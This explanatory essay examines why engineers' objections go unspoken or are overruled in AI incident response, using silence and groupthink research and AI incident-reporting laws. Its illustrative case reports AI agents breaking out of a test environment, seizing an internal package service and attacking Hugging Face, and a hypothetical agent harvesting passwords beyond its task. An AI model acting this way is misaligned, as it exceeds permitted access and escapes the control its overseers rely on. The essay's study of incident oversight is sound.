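# Why technical dissent goes unspoken in high-stakes AI incident decisions

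## Unspoken objections and the decisions an AI incident forces

When a running AI system misbehaves, a few people have to decide quickly what to do. Technical dissent is disagreement with their decision by someone who knows how the system works. Psychologists and management scholars have studied such dissent, and why it so often has no effect, since the 1970s. Inquiries into spaceflight disasters found that some engineers had seen the danger but either kept quiet when it mattered or spoke up without effect. The newest cases come from AI companies, but there is still little public record of who said what inside them.

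In a hypothetical incident, a monitoring tool reports at 2:10 a.m. that a company's coding agent, an AI model that customers use to write and run software, has been requesting passwords from an internal server it has no reason to contact. Six people join a call: the on-call engineer who received the alert, an incident commander who runs the response, a security engineer, the product's manager, a company lawyer, and a researcher who tested the agent before its release. The security engineer proposes blocking the agent's access to that server and leaving everything else until morning. After ten minutes, the others seem content with this plan. The researcher doubts it is enough, because in testing she once saw copies of the agent leave passwords in a shared folder, where other copies picked them up. She isn't certain that the released version still does this, but if it does, blocking the server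 will do nothing about the passwords already taken.

She has a technical objection, which is a reason, based on knowledge of the system, not to do what the group is about to do. The group is making an incident decision, a choice made while an AI system may be causing harm.

All of this can happen with a system that has no customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, the attack was driven by an internal research model that it never meant to release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that models used inside AI companies face little outside oversight, so an objection from staff may be the only one. "Deployed" therefore includes internal use here, although some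 laws define the word more narrowly.

### The choices open to the group

Companies divide these decisions differently, but in software operations, letting a system *continue* usually requires no order. The on-call engineer often makes that choice alone by judging that an alert needs no response, and if the judgment is wrong, the harm continues and may spread. Security staff can generally *restrict* the system on their own authority by cutting off a tool, a network connection or a group of users. If they choose the wrong restriction, the real route stays open while everyone believes the problem is contained, which is what the researcher fears.

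A *pause* stops the system altogether. Because customers lose their service, the incident commander or a senior manager tends to make the decision, and everyone can see the harm from a needless pause and who ordered it. To *roll back* is to return to an earlier version, normally on an engineering lead's decision. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and it can destroy evidence. Lawyers and executives usually decide whether to *notify* customers, other companies or the authorities. If they act too early, they may accuse the wrong party or publish a weakness that others can still exploit, but a long delay keeps people from protecting themselves in time. Whoever ordered the pause commonly decides when to *resume*, and if that decision is wrong, the incident happens again after everyone has relaxed.

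OpenAI's staff went through most of this list in ten days. The agents had taken over an internal service called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool flagged their activity on June 27, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff judged the evaluation did not need to stop. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI did not take the service offline, revoke credentials or tell the vendor, JFrog, about the flaw until the service failed on July 4. Evaluations resumed on July 7. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face began the next day, according to the dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents got out through a separate flaw in the same software, which OpenAI's technical report describes as previously unknown, so dealing with the known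 flaw had not made it safe to resume.

### Four ways an objection fails

The researcher's objection is *withheld* if she never states it to anyone who could act on it, whether she says nothing on the call or mentions her doubt the next day to a friend in another department. It is *softened* if she says only that it might be worth keeping an eye on the passwords, and the others hear a task for the morning when she meant a reason to stop tonight. It is *undelivered* if she states it plainly in a private message to the on-call engineer, who is busy reading logs and never passes it on to the commander, who makes the decision. It is *overruled* if she tells the commander everything, and the commander weighs one uncertain test result against thousands of customers and leaves the agent running.

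The four cases look the same from outside, because in each one somebody knew and the agent kept running, but they need different remedies. A withheld objection needs something that makes speaking safer or harder to avoid, such as a pre-mortem, an exercise in which the group assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Inviting people to speak does little for a softened objection, because the person who holds it has already spoken. Somebody has to ask her whether she means "stop". An undelivered objection needs a better route. One proposed remedy is a dissent channel, a formal path on which staff must record a technical objection and someone must answer it.

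None of this helps once the decision-maker has heard the objection and decided against it. At that point, only stop authority or the burden of proof can change the outcome. Stop authority lets a named person or role halt an activity without first winning agreement. The burden of proof determines whether those who want to continue or those who want to stop must make their case when the evidence is unclear. Unlike an unspoken objection, an overruled one has been judged by the decision-maker. That judgment may have been right, though this is easy to forget after a disaster. Engineers raise many concerns that come to nothing, and a manager who stopped for all of them could not run a service.

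Press accounts tend to describe all four as "ignored warnings". *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the summary, the executives "ignored" them, but also replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. By the employees' account, no new security measures followed. "Ignored" is a fair description of the result but the wrong diagnosis, because the two employees raised their concerns in writing with people who had the power to act, and got an answer. On these facts, the executives overruled them because of the schedule, so making OpenAI's staff more comfortable about speaking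 up would not have changed what happened.

Cases where nobody has recognized the problem also get counted as silence, but they should not be, because there is no objection to voice. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to Fortune, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), reconstructing events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they were used in the attack. Candor does not help people who have not yet recognized the problem. They need better monitoring or a red team, meaning people assigned to find a system's failures by attacking or misusing it.

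It can be hard to tell whether people withheld an objection or never had one, because they can stop recognizing warning signs. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. The on-call decision of June 27 is hard to classify for this reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If somebody on that shift thought the run should stop but kept quiet, this was a case of unspoken dissent. If nobody thought so, it was a misjudgment, and encouraging people to speak up would not have prevented it.

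### Three research traditions

The research most directly relevant to unspoken objections is on organizational silence, which asks why employees who see a problem keep it to themselves. It builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which describes how people leave or complain when an organization they belong to gets worse. Management scholars adopted the word *voice* for speaking up about a problem at work. They use *silence* for knowingly withholding a concern, so the term excludes people who have nothing to say. In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken named the field and shifted attention from timid individuals to the organization. They argued that managers' own beliefs and fear of bad news can teach a whole workforce that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

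Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's desire to agree overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. He introduced it in the early 1970s, drawing on historical cases that included the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The theory concerns how members influence one another, so it would explain how five people on the invented call each take the others' calm as evidence, and why the researcher begins to discount what she saw when she hears no one else object. Later tests of the theory have given it mixed support.

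Psychological safety is a shared belief in a team that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing with the boss. It helps explain why the same engineer will object in one meeting and stay silent in another. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis used the term in the 1960s for what people need in order to change, and Amy Edmondson measured it as a property of teams in a 1999 study of a manufacturing company. The idea has since entered AI regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

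All three traditions deal mainly with whether people speak up and how frankly. They are less useful for understanding objections that get lost between offices or that a manager hears and rejects.

### Reporting deadlines and the time to contain

The law sets deadlines for one incident decision, whether to notify authorities. California's deadlines are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and also protects certain employees who report dangers. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify regulators of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains. Providers can meet that duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. Notification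 rules in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes the Illinois act.

| Rules | First report due | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 as signed in 2025 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the critical safety incident (for the 24 hours, the imminent risk) |
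| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk as in California | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
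| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |

Under the European code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

California's deadline applies only to the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in SB 53. Two require death or bodily injury, either after unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a loss of control. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed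 to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in below the reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

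The starting points in the table matter when doubts go unspoken. If a deadline runs from discovery, a company may be slow to discover an incident when nobody voices a suspicion. New York's wording reduces this problem because the clock starts once the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if no one declares one. The section leaves open whether one engineer's private suspicion counts as something the developer has learned.

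These deadlines are meant to inform governments rather than to contain incidents. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study behind much of SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called for incident reporting so that governments could learn what harms arise in practice, since no safety policy prevents all of them. Containment has to happen within minutes or hours. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI found evidence of its own part in it on July 20. Even the European code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, counted from that discovery, would have allowed a report as late as July 25, twelve days after the peak.

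## Why a person who sees a problem says nothing

To speak in time, the researcher on the 2:10 a.m. call must notice that the agent's behavior resembles what she saw in testing and decide that the resemblance matters. She must also think that the others might act on what she tells them, and be willing to accept whatever consequences follow. She may say nothing if any of these conditions is missing. Researchers who study silence have concentrated on futility and fear, and know less about how people notice a problem and decide that it matters.

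### Noticing a sign and judging that it matters

People easily miss a danger that nobody has met before. In *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities*, Park, Tangirala and colleagues studied ambiguous threats, meaning complex, unprecedented events that are hard to predict and may do harm. Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) had earlier used the phrase in *Facing ambiguous threats* for the foam damage to the wing of the space shuttle Columbia. Through workplace surveys and preregistered experiments, Park and colleagues found that employees facing such threats can overlook faults in their own organization's processes and products. The effect was stronger among employees who considered their managers capable and caring, apparently because they assumed that such managers could handle the trouble. Trust in a manager seems to have made these employees look less closely, although one would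 expect it to make them speak up.

In *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, Park and Tangirala (2025) attribute silence to mental overload and reliance on leaders, and recommend training staff to recognize threats. *Hyunsun Park's Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice*, Georgia Tech's profile of the lead author, reports that the research had more than 1,400 participants. It quotes an interviewee who noticed that some readings were off but wasn't sure they were serious, and stayed quiet to avoid raising a false alarm. Strictly speaking, this research is about objections that never formed, but in practice these are hard to separate from objections that people keep to themselves.

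Doubt about their own knowledge can keep people silent. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Amy Edmondson describes research that Enno Siemsen and colleagues conducted at several US manufacturing and service companies. They found that a psychologically safe workplace helps people speak up despite such doubt.

### Rules that nobody states

Some people are sure of what they saw but say nothing, and cannot point to any threat that stopped them. James Detert and Edmondson studied this at a large multinational high-tech company. According to HR Magazine, they interviewed more than 230 employees from every level about times when the employees had or had not spoken up to a superior. Detert and Edmondson traced the silence to a few beliefs that employees took for granted, and called these beliefs implicit voice theories.

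Detert and Edmondson's 2011 paper lists five beliefs that keep people from speaking up. People believe that speaking up will harm their careers, and that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem. They believe that the boss feels ownership of current practices and will take criticism of them personally. They also believe that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. People who hold such beliefs may stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson wrote, in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that reluctance to speak can feel like "a sense of inappropriateness".

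*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* reports that the beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for personality, attitudes and working conditions. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations. People in the same team or organization tended to hold similar beliefs, and these shared beliefs explained their motives for silence better than managers' openness and the general climate did alone. The data could not show how the beliefs developed over time, so like-minded people may simply have ended up together.

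At least two of these rules apply to the researcher on the call. One requires data, and she has only an uncertain memory. She would also have to contradict, in front of five people, a plan that the commander seems ready to accept. Looking up the old test records might give her the proof she needs, but it could easily take longer than the call.

### Forty interviews and the 85 percent

The best-known figure on silence comes from a small set of interviews. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They asked whether the employees had ever felt unable to raise a concern openly with a boss or anyone else higher up, and 34 of them (85 percent) said yes. NYU Stern's *Vice Dean Morrison & Prof. Milliken's research on organizational silence is featured* (2013)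 reproduces a newspaper column whose writer later described the interviews as a survey of "executives across industries".

A yes meant only that the interviewee had stayed silent at least once, so it doesn't measure how often people do. Answering another question, about half of the interviewees said they generally felt comfortable raising problems with those above them, 23 percent did not feel comfortable at all, and the rest could do so only with certain people or on certain subjects. Most of this last group could talk about a specific task or project but not about wider organizational matters. A technical objection during an incident falls between the two, because it concerns a task but also challenges a decision that someone senior is about to make.

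When Milliken and colleagues asked interviewees why they had kept quiet, 30 percent mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, 22.5 percent feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20 percent did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. Interviewees could give several reasons. Milliken and colleagues reconstruct the practical consequences of the label that interviewees seemed to have in mind: colleagues trust a "troublemaker" less, leave her out of discussions and stop cooperating, and she can then no longer do her job well. An engineer who delays an incident response will still need help from the same colleagues afterward.

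The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events, and none of the published answers is about an emergency. The interviews are good evidence of what people worry about but cannot establish how common silence is.

### When speaking pays

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice of whether to speak up to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its likelihood. In a made-up example, the researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is still sharing passwords, and a 10 percent chance that the others will act on her warning. She values averting the harm at 100, in any unit, and being wrong in front of the commander at minus 2.

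Suppose a person who sees a problem has a 10% chance of being right, and if she is right, a 10% chance that others will listen. If the harm she might avert is 100 units and the embarrassment of being wrong is 2, the expected benefit of speaking is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, while the expected embarrassment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. She therefore stays silent, even though the harm is fifty times as large as the embarrassment.

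In general, with *p* for the chance that the danger is real, *h* for the chance of being heard, *B* for the value of averting the harm and *C* for the cost of being wrong, speaking pays when

*p* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

| Case | Danger real | Heard | Cost of being wrong | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Speaking pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | No |
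| Others more likely to listen | 10% | 30% | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Mistakes cost less | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Researcher surer of her facts | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Certain hearing, but her job at risk | 10% | 100% | 50 | 10 | 45 | No |

Futility and fear can therefore be reduced separately, and from the starting point a modest reduction in either is enough to make her speak. She would speak if the chance of being heard rose above 18 percent, or if the penalty for being wrong fell below about 1.1. Better information also works. A colleague who could quickly check the old test records and raise her estimate of the danger to 17 percent would help as much as a more receptive commander. But reducing only futility or only fear is not always enough. If nobody will ever act on what she says, speaking has no benefit, and no reassurance makes it worthwhile. Even a commander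 who is certain to listen would not make speaking worthwhile if she could lose her job over a mistake.

The example makes the favorable assumption that she loses the 2 only when she is wrong. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, however, feared becoming known as complainers whether or not the problem was real. If she loses the 2 in either case, the chance of being heard has to exceed 20 percent for speaking up to be worthwhile.

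Her 100 is also a private value, and the company may have much more at stake, so her silence can be reasonable for her and still bad for the company. Suppose that averting the harm is worth 10,000 to the company. Her warning would then be worth 100 to it on average, and the company would be better off if she spoke as long as a needless pause cost it less than about 1,100.

The formula is best read as a list of what pushes people toward speaking or silence, not as a description of how they think, since nobody does this arithmetic on a call. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, and so tend to overestimate the danger of speaking. The beliefs that Detert and Edmondson describe may keep a person from weighing these factors at all.

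There is some evidence that psychological safety and perceived impact, the sense that speaking up will change something, are distinct influences on whether people speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that voice and silence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If silence were just the absence of voice, the correlation should be close to −1. Perceived impact was more closely tied to voice, and psychological safety to silence.

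*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary on the Psych Safety website, describes a meta-analysis of 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice that the predictors explained, and psychological safety accounted for 28 percent. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85 percent and perceived impact for 11 percent. Sherf and colleagues then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Employees' voice and silence did not predict their later sense of safety or impact, which makes reverse causation less likely. A separate meta-analysis, *When is silence golden?*, similarly found that autonomy mattered more for voice and psychological safety more for silence.

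These percentages do not carry over directly to an incident. On any single issue a person either speaks or does not, as Psych Safety notes, and speaking up and staying silent stop being simple opposites only when researchers add them up over many issues or months. On the call, the researcher's hopes and fears both affect the same choice. The commander can still learn from the result that an engineer who raises plenty of concerns may be withholding the one that matters.

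### How silence spreads

The researcher's estimates of *h* and *C* come partly from her colleagues. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a theory of how a whole workforce arrives at the same pessimistic estimates. They based the theory on earlier research and collected no new data.

According to *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of their argument, senior managers regard criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Many also assume that employees act in their own interest, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way keep decision-making to themselves, rarely ask for opinions, and treat objections to a plan as resistance to change.

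Employees then share what they have seen and heard. For example, someone disagrees in a meeting and later misses an expected promotion. Nobody outside the decision knows why, but word spreads that she was passed over for dissenting, and people who never saw a dissenter punished become certain that it happens. Management may take the resulting silence for agreement. The 2003 interviews partly fit this account. Of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise something, 26 said that colleagues knew of the issue and were equally uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others.

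According to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, more recent research shows that managers often avoid asking for input because they lack the authority to act on it and have short-term targets to meet, and that threatened egos matter less than people think. Confident managers may even ask less often than insecure ones, unless something prompts them to consider another person's point of view. The reason matters because a company should train or replace managers who are defensive, but give more authority to those who cannot act on what they hear.

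A good immediate boss may not be enough to get people to speak up. *Speaking up to higher-ups* draws on 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research-and-development units at a high-tech multinational. It concludes that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, shape whether employees think they can speak. Even when the commander on an incident call is approachable, an engineer may stay silent because an executive two levels up punished the last person who stopped a release.

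### Psychological safety and its critics

Edmondson's work on psychological safety grew out of an unexpected result in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. She expected the better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She concluded that nurses on these teams were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. An assistant who did not know the error rates visited the units and judged those with higher recorded rates to be more open. The sample was very small, and a count of reported errors cannot fully separate teams that report more from teams that make more errors. Still, the study shows why a short incident log can mean either few incidents or few reports.

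In Edmondson's 1999 manufacturing study, members of 51 teams answered questions such as whether their team held mistakes against them. Teams with more psychological safety showed more "learning behavior", such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that showed more of this behavior tended to perform better.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled the research that followed, covering 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Across the eight samples that measured voice, with 4,758 people, its correlation with psychological safety was .31. The relationship is real but loose, and corresponds to just under a tenth of the differences between people in how much they speak up. Psychological safety correlated more strongly with sharing information, at .52.

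Some of the other comparisons should make readers cautious. Psychological safety had a correlation of .40 with individual task performance when someone rated the performance, but only .07 when it was measured objectively. The correlation with performance averaged .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones. The gap was smaller, .35 against .26, for the broader group of helpful behaviors that includes voice. The correlation between psychological safety and good relations with leaders was .45 when the same people rated both and .29 when the ratings came from different sources, perhaps because a cheerful employee gives high marks to everything.

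Most of this evidence is also correlational. Teams may feel safe because members have spoken up before and nothing bad happened. Experiments can establish a cause, but they are less common. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes one laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. Participants in a laboratory, however, risk very little by speaking up.

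A recent survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, "Silence Kills 2.0", has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a press release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports that 32 percent of respondents indicated that they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 percent in 2005.

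The improvement may well be real, but it rests on people's own reports of speaking up, and the association's co-sponsor, Crucial Learning, sells courses in difficult conversations. The numbers also depend on what the researchers asked. Among respondents who had witnessed mistakes, 53 percent said they confronted the person directly and expressed their concerns in full, as did 47 percent of those who had witnessed broken rules. Many of the others may have softened their objections rather than stayed silent. Most of the situations in the survey also involve confronting a colleague, which is easier than stopping a boss.

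Other critics argue that organizations can have too much psychological safety. *The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023), a study of nursing and four other settings, found that very high levels can harm the performance of routine tasks, though the harm was smaller where team members felt collectively accountable. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli explains that nobody wants a nurse to try something different when giving medicine.

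Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* objects that nursing is hardly routine work. It also argues that the downturns are very small, come from sparse data and conflict with some of the study's own statistical models. If those criticisms hold, the finding is weak. Even if the finding is right, it applies only to the routine parts of an incident response, such as revoking a password, where the engineer should follow the procedure exactly. It does not apply to deciding whether revoking passwords will contain this particular agent.

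Edmondson responds to worries that psychological safety makes teams slack by arguing that safety and high standards are separate and that a team needs both. In HR Magazine, she calls workplaces with high standards and little safety the "anxiety zone," where people are afraid to speak and the quality of the work suffers.

### What is known about AI staff

None of these researchers set out to study AI developers. The closest group they studied was engineers and other employees of high-tech companies, so we can only infer that the findings apply to AI work. Some features of AI work plausibly make each judgment harder.

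Problems are harder to notice when their signs are unfamiliar. A new model constantly does odd things during testing, and staff have few past incidents to compare them with. If Park and colleagues are right, respect for the people who built the safeguards may also make everyone else less watchful.

When models change quickly, the knowledge behind an objection becomes less reliable. The unstated rule about having proof therefore most discourages people whose proof keeps going out of date. Suppose the researcher's doubts about the released version cut her estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 5. The expected benefit of speaking falls to 0.5 and the expected cost rises to 1.9, so she needs a 38 percent chance of being heard, up from 18 percent.

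Differences in prestige probably affect both the belief that speaking up is futile and the fear of doing it. In a post addressed to junior staff at AI safety organizations, the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent research group, describes a young researcher sitting across from someone whose famous papers she studied at university. She may reasonably think this person is more likely to be right, and she may also dread looking naive. The post invites people with less than five years' experience to fill in a survey about speaking up, but it reports no results. Any results might miss the most frightened people, since the survey relies on volunteers.

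Some features of AI work may make it easier to speak up. Skilled researchers can often find another job quickly, which makes annoying an employer less risky, although firings and restrictive exit agreements can raise the risk again. Two OpenAI employees did email top executives with their concerns, but such cases reach the press because somebody spoke, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same worry and kept it to themselves.

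Companies could learn more about why staff stay silent from the anonymous surveys that the EU's code of practice mentions. But asking whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns tests for fear, and people who think speaking up is a waste of time could still answer yes. To detect that belief, a company would also have to ask whether raising a concern has ever changed a decision.

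## How a group turns private doubts into agreement

An engineer can trust her boss, expect her colleagues to listen, and still end a call agreeing with a plan she doubted when it began. Several processes can produce this agreement, even in groups that are neither close-knit nor frightened. They are less famous than groupthink, the usual explanation, but have better support. People apply the word "groupthink" to almost any bad committee decision, although the evidence for the full theory is weak.

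### Janis's model of groupthink

*Groupthink*, an early account of Janis's theory, starts from a question President Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961: how could he and his advisers, who were among the ablest people in Washington, have been so stupid? Janis argued that members of a close group come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, because each feels an inner need to avoid disunity. He did not think that fear had silenced Kennedy's advisers, and he expected deliberate silence from fear of punishment to become rarer as a group grew closer.

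By 1982 Janis had turned the idea into a causal chain, which Rose (2011) sets out in full in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*. Certain conditions make members strive for agreement, which produces recognizable symptoms and defective decision-making, and the decision then probably turns out badly.

| Part of the model | What Janis listed |
|---|---|
| Main condition | A cohesive group |
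| Structural faults | Isolation from outside opinion; a leader who pushes a preference; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and views |
| Provocative situation | Stress from an outside threat; low self-esteem after recent failures, or because the task seems too hard or poses a moral dilemma |
| Symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; unquestioned belief in the group's morality; explaining away warnings; stereotypes of opponents; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who shield the leader and the group from bad news |
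| Defective decision-making | Members survey too few alternatives and objectives, skip the risks of the preferred plan, never reconsider rejected options, search poorly for information, read it with bias, and make no contingency plan |

Janis's best example of self-censorship is the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then a White House adviser. Schlesinger sent Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk a memorandum strongly opposing the invasion, but in the meetings he raised only "a few timid questions". He later recalled "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", but Janis points out that Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara held widely differing assumptions about the plan. Nobody discovered this because each took the others' silence for agreement.

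Two men acted as mindguards. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party, said the president had made up his mind, and told him not to push any further. Rusk knew that three officials outside the group strongly objected but never told the group, so their objections were undelivered in the sense used earlier. The president contributed too by letting the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it. When he went round the table for votes at the most crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger.

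### What the tests found

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the existing case studies and laboratory experiments and found little support for this. In one experiment, Carrie Leana asked groups of students to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Members of groups that had already worked together on class projects censored themselves less than members of groups that had not, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Two other laboratory studies also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality.

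Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, came closer to producing groupthink deliberately. They made some groups feel more united by giving them labels and talking about what members had in common. They threatened some groups by saying the discussion would be videotaped and shown to training classes if the group did poorly. Groups that were both united and threatened made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did groups that were neither. In a later experiment, groups under the same pressure made better decisions if they had an excuse ready for doing badly. Fear of looking incompetent as a group may therefore harm decisions more than closeness does.

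The evidence on leadership is more consistent. Matie Flowers had groups play school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher, and gave each member some facts that the others lacked. Groups whose leaders she had trained to be directive brought up fewer facts and fewer solutions. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed less with their group's choice than members of other groups did. An incident commander who opens with a plan may get the same sort of agreement and have no way of telling how little the team privately supports the plan.

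Studies of historical decisions found similar results. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with an ideal description of groupthink. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted a drive to agree, while cohesion and a stressful situation hardly did. Clark McCauley reanalyzed eight decisions and found that all the groups were cohesive but only six showed groupthink. The best predictors were isolation, similarity among members, and a leader who promoted a preference.

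A third archival study supports the last link in the chain. Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises for the seven decision defects, and the more defects they found, the worse the outcome was for American interests. All this work relies heavily on accounts by people who knew how events turned out, and a historian who knows that an invasion failed will look harder for a meeting where somebody should have objected.

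Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, thinks the theory has almost no empirical support. His main evidence is an experiment that Won-Woo Park published in 2000, the most ambitious attempt to test the whole model. Park had 64 four-person groups of students spend 50 minutes role-playing a difficult decision, and checked 23 of the relationships that the theory predicts. Two came out as predicted, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Park called this partial support, which overstates the result, because 23 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one significant result by chance.

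Janis meant his theory for severe stress, as Aldag acknowledges, so defenders can reply that students who have just met, making a decision without consequences, are nothing like a cabinet in a crisis. But the theory then rests mostly on historical cases, and the evidence from those has weakened. In 1998 Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had become available since Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and consulted outside experts more than Janis suggested. Robert Kennedy's warning at the party fits this reading as well as Janis's. If the president had already decided for political reasons, he overruled Schlesinger, and a franker discussion in the cabinet room might have changed little.

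Robert Baron agreed in a 2005 review that the symptoms of groupthink are real but disagreed with Janis about their causes. He argued that they appear in many kinds of ordinary groups without the special conditions Janis described, and he proposed three other conditions: members identify with the group, the group has a noticeable norm, and members doubt their own ability to judge the problem. A team handling strange behavior by a new AI model could easily meet all three. Baron's argument also weakens every case study in which investigators found self-censorship before a disaster, because if self-censorship is common everywhere, they will find it before good decisions too.

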